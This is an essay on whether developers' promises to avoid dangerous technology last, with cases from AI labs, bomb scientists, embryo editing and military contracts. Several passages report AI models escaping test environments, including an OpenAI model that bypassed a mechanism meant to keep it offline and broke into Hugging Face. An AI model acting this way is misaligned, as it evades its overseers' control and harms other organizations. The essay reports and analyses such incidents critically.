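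AI partly meets the condition about numbers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but many more people can modify a model once its developer has published the weights. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs fissile material, and the nuclear powers control most of it. Ted Taylor, an American bomb designer, once mentioned a method "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". After his remarks appeared in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs, but they had no plutonium.

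The financial incentive is also far larger. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share offering described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By contrast, the cobalt bomb that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1950 had no obvious buyers, and Nielsen knows of nobody who has built one. Szilard thought a small number of them could make the whole world uninhabitable.

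Whether AI developers can draw a clear line depends on what they want to exclude. Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of about 128,000 genomes, is a difficult case. The Arc Institute left out every virus that infects animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells, and the resulting model is very bad at designing viruses that infect humans. But Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly undo this by training the model further on the missing viruses, and gene therapists have a good reason to do so, because they use such viruses to carry treatments into patients' cells. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes John von Neumann's more general argument, made in 1955, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...".

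Harmful uses of a technology can sometimes be separated from its other uses. In 1995, diplomats distinguished lasers that blind from lasers that measure distance by looking at what a weapon was designed to do. An AI company can try something similar by refusing particular uses, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

Defenders of these promises can still dispute that somebody will eventually build everything. Nielsen argues that the number of possible technologies grows so fast as knowledge advances that people will never invent most of them. Which ones they do invent depends on their institutions and on what they choose to pursue. If he is right, a developer who avoids a dangerous line of work may keep the technology from ever being invented, at least where the discovery is not an obvious next step.

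### What one scientist can do to a norm

Human embryo editing had several of the same advantages in 2018. It needed skilled people, no company was making money from it, and the organizers of a 2015 international summit had declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Yet that November He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. He had edited a gene called CCR5 in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV.

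Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans. Some advised him against going ahead, but none stopped him or warned the public. The norm also had gaps, since a committee of the American national academies had concluded in 2017 that trials of embryo editing might be acceptable under strict conditions. He Jiankui cited the committee's work in his defence.

Other scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. As with gas after 1915, people treated the act as a violation of the rule, and the rule became stricter. But the commercial temptation to edit embryos has grown. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing,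 while saying that they would put safety first.

How much this should reassure defenders of such promises depends on how much damage a single breach does. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and a norm that nearly everyone keeps may be good enough for embryo editing. If the warning in Science is right, that level of compliance would not be enough for mirror bacteria, because one escaped strain could be a catastrophe.

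### The AI executives' pledge of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leading American AI companies made a joint promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", after several of them had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. President Donald Trump signed it with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The White House also calls it an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

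The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
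- An internal team will make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and will see that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

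These promises are about procedure, so it would be hard for a taboo to form around them. The companies named no application they would refuse to build and no level of danger at which they would stop. A company could therefore build the worst version of its technology and keep the pledge, provided it monitored the model, hired an auditor and told its board.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House also announced no means of enforcing the agreement against a company that breaks its word. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

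The promise was also quick and easy to make. Zuckerberg began thinking about it only the week before, at a White House state dinner, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. These had not always worked. One OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

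The pledge is incomplete as a point of agreement among rivals. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). All six signatories are American, and Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety at about the same time (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the pledge a start, whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Critics who fear that promises replace laws will prefer Amodei's reading but expect Sacks's to prevail.

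The best evidence for the defenders came two months later, on 3 December, when officials met the six companies again and obtained deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

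The pledge is still voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. But a vague promise has become more specific, much as defenders would predict, and employees and reporters can now ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor.

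## The case that developers should not be the ones drawing the line

Some critics don't want developers to draw the line at all, whereas sceptics and defenders of these promises argue mostly about whether developers will stay behind it. Some scientists think a company that promises not to build the worst version has usually built most of it already, so anyone who objects should have refused the earlier work. Pentagon officials and civil-liberties lawyers, who disagree on most other issues, think elected governments should set the limits.

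### Wiener and Rotblat

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Such a gun has to predict where a bomber will be when the shell arrives. Much the same mathematics of prediction and correction can steer a missile towards a city. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused in a letter that the Atlantic Monthly published as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

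Wiener wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not "a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had handed "unlimited powers" to the people they least trusted. He also thought that anyone who spread information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He therefore drew his line at sharing information, and did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Strand reports in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that he also cancelled a talk at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the military was funding it.

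Wiener knew that refusing to share his paper would not stop the missile. The researcher who had asked for it could get it elsewhere with enough effort, so Wiener called his protest "pro forma". Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist newspaper Labor Action, thought the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener soon came close to agreeing. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he described the fast computer as an ideal "central nervous system" for any automatic machinery. He concluded that scientists could not suppress such a field, because if they withdrew, the least responsible engineers would develop it.

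Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had been willing to go much further than Wiener. He joined the Allied atomic bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and he thought the Allies needed one only to threaten retaliation. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he wrote that he "never envisaged that we should use it". But he had no say over its use. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

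In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Many others had joined mainly because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and Rotblat asked why they stayed. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article, gives their reasons. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, so they remained after the German project ended. An AI company that starts building a dangerous system because a rival might get there first could likewise find that it has other reasons to finish.

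### Bengio's letter

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked employees of the leading AI companies to follow Rotblat's example. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio admits that he used to play down such dangers because he needed to believe in his work. He rejects the argument that America must beat China, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally.

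For Bengio, the worst version is an AI system that people cannot control, and a company can't avoid building one unless it knows how to prevent that loss of control. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". He still wants people to build AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design systems that won't scheme against their users, and he writes in his letter that it lacks "people like you". The letter is therefore partly an attempt to recruit readers, though that doesn't make its warning wrong.

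Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks companies can still draw the line at release. *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he drew a comparison with a self-driving car that engineers don't know how to make safe, and advised, "Don't ship it". But Huang added that if a lab could not contain even its experiments, it would have to shut down. A promise about release would come too late for a model that escapes during testing, because it does its damage before anyone has decided whether to release it. OpenAI's models had already escaped during testing and broken into another company's systems.

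### What people give up by leaving

Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and people who leave lose both. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on how to control future systems more capable than people, gives an example of what insiders can achieve in *Principles for the AGI Race*. While he was there, the company drafted its Preparedness Framework, which rates the danger of its models on a scale that ends at "Critical". The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical, and a senior executive asked whether the company might want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, which outsiders could hardly have argued for because they had not seen the draft.

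But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the internal advisers. Saunders resigned, and he writes that many or all of the people who spoke up for the promise in that discussion have also left the company.

People who stay may have little influence anyway. In 1945 Szilard and other scientists on the bomb project petitioned President Truman to offer Japan public surrender terms before using the weapon. According to Saunders, the petition never reached Truman, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

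A departure has little effect on colleagues if they don't know the reason for it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Departing OpenAI employees signed agreements under which they could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticized the company, although it backed away from these after they became public. Rotblat gained influence later by helping to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organization in 1995. The prize came half a century after he left Los Alamos, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long.

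Recent departures have been more public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, which important staff members still at the company endorsed. Shortly before, Joe Benton had left the company's safety team to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety.

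The effect of leaving depends largely on how many people leave. A company can replace one worried researcher, perhaps with someone less worried. If most of them left together, the company might have to slow down for lack of skilled staff, or it might carry on with nobody left to object. Saunders suggests that people in such a race write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. He also lists signs that it is time to leave, such as having information withheld from them or seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. Rotblat's reason for joining gave him such a condition, and he acted on it when the German project ended.

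### Taking the hacking out of a coding model

Nobody would need to refuse the earlier work if developers could remove the worst version and keep the rest. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, tried to do this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to let anyone download. It aimed not to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

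Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its predecessor, Kimi K3, much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

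Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run an attacker's code. A version that Moonshot trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. The older K3 scored 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

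Moonshot made the build that scored 90.5% only for comparison and never released it. The score of the model people could download rose from 33.3% to 81%. Without the cuts it would have risen by about 57 percentage points, so the cuts removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the gain. They also doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. That looks more impressive, but an attacker can try more than three times and may need only one flaw. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also found large gains over K3 despite the cuts, with scores rising from 58% to 95% on one hacking test and from 41% to 64% on a broader index.

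The comparison shows that a developer can weaken a dangerous skill by removing training material. The released model still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding coding test, so the cuts can't have done much harm to its ordinary work. The comparison also suggests that a model can learn most of the hacking skill from general coding training.

Moonshot's test does not show that deeper cuts would fail. Moonshot started from K3, which presumably kept whatever it had learned about security, and a company that filtered its data from the beginning might remove more. The test also didn't measure how easily someone could restore the skill by training the downloaded model on the missing material. Nielsen thinks that would be quick for Evo 2, the DNA model whose makers left human viruses out of its training data.

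The older model, K3, provides some evidence that hacking skill can be separated from general ability. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a test in which British and American government evaluators had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, whereas the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Yet K3 did well on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been worse at hacking because Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking. If that is right, leaving out this material produced a capable model that was worse at hacking. But K3 came out in July, and by October further training had made its successor far better at it.

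Hacking may be an unusually hard skill to remove from a model, because programmers need the same skill to find flaws and fix them. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organizations check old software that nobody else inspects. Most biologists who use a DNA model don't need it to design human viruses. So the argument that the line comes too late is stronger for a coding model than for a DNA model, at least until somebody retrains the DNA model.

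### A contractor's veto

Even if developers could perfectly separate the worst version of a technology from the rest, somebody would still have to decide what counts as the worst. People can approve of a company's decision and still object to the company making it. In September 2026 the journalist Jasper Jackson wrote about the scrapping of an OpenAI model called Astra 6.1. According to the headline, it was a good call, but "OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it".

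The Pentagon made a similar objection when Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on a standard of "all lawful purposes", and its leaders accused Anthropic of seeking to "personally control" the armed forces. The argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and commanders answer for obeying them, while nobody elects the head of a software company. A firm that sells trucks to the army doesn't choose where soldiers drive them. There is also a practical objection, which is that an army with a hundred suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden operations, would have to plan around every list, and a supplier might reinterpret its list in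 the middle of a war.

However, a seller that states its terms before the sale is not overruling the government, which can refuse them and buy from someone else. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The complaint that developers have a veto would be more serious if only one company could supply the technology.

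The case against developers drawing the line is stronger for some promises than for others. The robot makers who promised not to arm their robots left the government free to ask someone else, and few people think democracy obliges citizens to work on every lawful weapon. Wiener admitted that it might sound arbitrary to act as the censor of his own ideas, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". A use restriction interferes more than a refusal to build, because it limits what an elected government may do with something it has already bought.

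The danger of a conditional promise is that the company will allow too much. When it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it also decides how much risk everyone else must bear. Saunders thinks such decisions need the broadest legitimate authority available, ideally including people outside the United States. At the least, he wants some of the people deciding to have no conflict of interest. He doubts that even safety researchers who have spent years building a system and making it safe can judge its dangers well.

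### Privacy by negotiation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon but objected to relying on the company to protect privacy. In March 2026 EFF complained that "the state of your privacy is being decided by contract negotiations" between technology companies and the government, neither of which has a good record on civil liberties. Briefly's *The Anthropic-DOD Conflict* reproduces EFF's conclusion that it is good when chief executives do the right thing, but "not a sustainable or reliable solution to build our rights on". EFF wants legal limits on the data the government can collect. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee in June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights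 from Government AI*).

EFF and the Pentagon therefore agree that the law, not a company's promise, should settle how the government uses AI. They disagree about whether existing law is good enough, and about what a company may do in the meantime. For example, Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* points out that the government can buy information about Americans from commercial data brokers. One purchase might show where a phone has been and another what its owner bought. Anthropic warned that AI can combine such harmless-looking details into "a comprehensive picture of any person’s life", automatically and for huge numbers of people.

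Under the Pentagon's standard, the supplier should allow the data to be bought and analysed if doing so is lawful. EFF argues that the same example shows why Congress must change the law, and that a company may refuse to help until it does. EFF also argued in court that the government may not force a company to rewrite its code for the government's purposes. A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the court did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

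The two sides also trust different parts of the government. The Pentagon's standard relies heavily on the executive branch, whose own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is lawful. EFF thinks the government interprets the law loosely and exploits its loopholes, so it relies on Congress instead.

### While the law is missing

People who want the law to decide have to say what should happen when the law is decades old. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told ACLU readers that privacy laws are "lagging decades behind" what the government can do with AI. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a court brief that this gap makes Anthropic's demand for strict limits more important (ACLU and CDT, 2026). *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, also said that Congress wrote the surveillance laws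 before anyone could imagine these uses of AI, and asked lawmakers to revisit them.

New laws may take a while. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Supporters of regulation also disagree about who should write the rules. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Bengio joined some 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator. Bengio would like governments to set the limits but doubts they will in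 time, which is partly why he wants employees to leave now.

Mbamalu and John (2026), two ACLU staff members, draw the opposite conclusion from the same delay. In *Companies Can’t Afford to Wait for Congress to Get it Right*, they argue that lawmakers tend to respond after harm has occurred and have yet to deal with AI surveillance. Technology executives can see the dangers of their products earlier, so they want executives to build in civil rights protections during development. That would leave companies drawing the line for now, which EFF considers an unreliable basis for people's rights. But if companies stopped drawing it before Congress acted, only the old laws would limit government surveillance.

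## Do promises last when keeping them becomes expensive?

If companies are going to set the limits until legislators do, it matters whether they keep those limits in place. A company can sincerely promise not to sell something, then find a few years later that keeping the promise costs far more than anyone expected. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, because the managers who make a promise can't bind the managers who will have to keep it, even when they are the same people.

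### When a company does better by breaking its word

A company that cares only about money keeps its promise as long as p × L is greater than G, where G is what it gains by breaking the promise, L is what it loses if people notice, and p is the chance that they notice.

Suppose people are certain to notice a broken promise (p = 1) and the company would then lose $100 million (L). It would refuse a forbidden contract worth $20 million, because signing would leave it $80 million worse off. But it would sign one worth $200 million and come out $100 million ahead, even though it made the same promise in both cases and may have meant it.

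A company that could hide the work would break its promise for less money. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is only $10 million, so even the $20 million contract is worth signing. A company can instead announce that its policy has changed, in which case p is 1 and only L matters. Inspections and leaks therefore deter secret breaches but not open withdrawals. L may also be smaller after an open withdrawal, because the company hasn't lied and can give its reasons.

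What a company gains by breaking its promise and what it loses can both change after the promise is made. The gain includes any punishment the company escapes by giving way, as well as the money in the contract. The loss tends to fall when rivals drop the same promise, because engineers who want to resign in protest then have fewer places to go. Comparing gains with losses also leaves out managers who would turn down work they think is wrong even if the company lost money as a result. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 may be an example, although Anthropic was known for caution and so also had an unusually large reputation to lose.

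### Google from Maven to the drone swarm

Google made its promise under pressure from its own staff. It had been helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. They ruled out four kinds of application, which Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* lists:

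- technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

An outsider could tell fairly easily if Google broke its rule on weapons. The other three rules depended on Google's own view of what counted as overall harm, or of which norms the world had accepted.

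The promise cost Google little at first. *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, in The Next Web, puts the Maven contract at a few million dollars, while Google's parent company took in about $137 billion in 2018. The staff who objected to the contract were expensive to replace. That October, Google gave up a larger opportunity when it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited its promise as one reason, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and said it also lacked some of the required certifications. Many observers expected Amazon to win anyway, so Google probably gave up much less than $10 billion.

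The potential gains from military work grew. Palantir took over Maven, and The Next Web reports that its investment in the project has since reached $13 billion. In December 2022, Google won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract. The contract didn't openly break Google's promise, because the company had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in areas other than weapons.

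On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a version that had no list of exclusions. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It thought democracies should lead and like-minded companies should help to support national security. The announcement doesn't mention weapons, but Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* compared the new principles with a copy of the page from February 2024 and found that the line about weapons had been removed.

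The first two reasons do little to explain why Google dropped the rule. The rule covered technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, so Google could have kept it while selling a general-purpose model to anyone, including an army. A framework from the G7 or a standards body also doesn't require a company to drop its own stricter rule. Only the argument about competition and national security gives Google a reason to want the freedom to make weapons. Five months after the change, the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic and xAI, having already given one to OpenAI.

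In place of the list, Google said it would assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also consider whether the work needed "bespoke" research or relied on general technology already widely available. A year later it withdrew from a weapons project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's proposal was among the successful ones in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. On 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting the proposal, Google told the government it was pulling out. The Pentagon wanted technology that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems, as quoted in SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.

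Google officially attributed the decision to a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw internal records showing that it followed an ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google was still refusing some weapons work a year after deleting its promise to do so. The financial sacrifice was probably modest, since the $100 million was for the whole contest. Nobody outside Google could have relied on the refusal, because the public learned of it from Bloomberg in late April, and Google can accept a similar project next year without withdrawing any public commitment.

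### Why the second staff protest failed

The drone news came out on the day Google confirmed another deal, which lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". One day earlier, more than 580 employees had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web, and a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The signatures later reached about a thousand, but Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

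Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees what had changed since 2018. Layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position, and some thought managers expected AI to replace engineers anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder to organize. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. All of this reduced L, since fewer people were likely to leave or protest together.

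The other changes raised G. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google would have fallen behind its competitors by refusing. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google had only a small contract to lose in 2018, but in 2026 it could also expect to be punished for refusing.

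The protesters of 2018 succeeded because Google needed them more than it needed the contract, and by 2026 it no longer seemed to. The deletion of the promise left employees in 2026 with no public rule on weapons to cite to their managers, but the employees of 2018 had won without one. The old wording might not have helped much anyway, since Google could have argued that injuring people was not the principal purpose of Gemini.

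### OpenAI and the word "military"

OpenAI dropped a broader rule more quietly. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare" purposes or to develop weapons. That day it removed the military ban but kept the one on weapons development. OpenAI said the change was meant to make the policies clearer, and reporters noticed the deletion within days.

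OpenAI then explained that some national-security work was beneficial and that the old policy might have ruled it out. Its example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build tools that protect widely used software from hackers. This is a reasonable argument for narrowing the ban, since a ban on all military use would also stop an army hospital from drafting its rosters with ChatGPT. But OpenAI deleted the whole ban when it could have made an exception for cybersecurity, and that also allowed work that looked less harmless. In December 2024 it joined Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won its Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

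In early 2026, after Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI signed a deal for classified work, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. In response, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI kept the contract.

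### What companies did about the cheaper promises

Few promises put $200 million at stake, and companies neglect some that cost less to keep. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they would keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports low scores, based on a detailed rubric by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues.

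The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats or pays outsiders who report flaws. They then scored 16 companies yes or no on each indicator. Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 answers, using documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

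The companies generally did best where they had reasons to act besides the promise. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which a company would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws. This is roughly what the formula predicts when nobody checks. One exception is labelling AI-generated sound and images, which had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies earned their score by default because they made no models that generate sound or images.

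Wang and her colleagues qualify their scores, noting that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything and that some wording was so vague that they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of abuse images. The paper also has at least one slip in its figures, giving the average for protecting model weights as both 17% and 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text but full marks in the table.

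The researchers also scored the companies only once and had no baseline, so the scores can't show whether the companies did more than they would have done without promising, or whether they kept doing it. There is a better record of promises that companies have revised in public.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Seoul promise of May 2024 could cost companies far more than anything they had promised the White House, because it might require them to stop developing or deploying a model. The 16 companies that made it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below their danger thresholds. How well the promise to stop holds up depends on these frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in February 2025. Several companies missed the deadline.

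Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the oldest of these frameworks. It is based on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote in the first version that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the safeguards in place fast enough, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

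For two years Anthropic loosened the details of its policy but left the commitment to pause in place. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams rush. It also admitted to some small lapses, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to write the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.

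In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a model for the first time. It also narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

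Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments".

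Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a post the same day. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved much harder than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial might have resolved the question, but more powerful models came out before it finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

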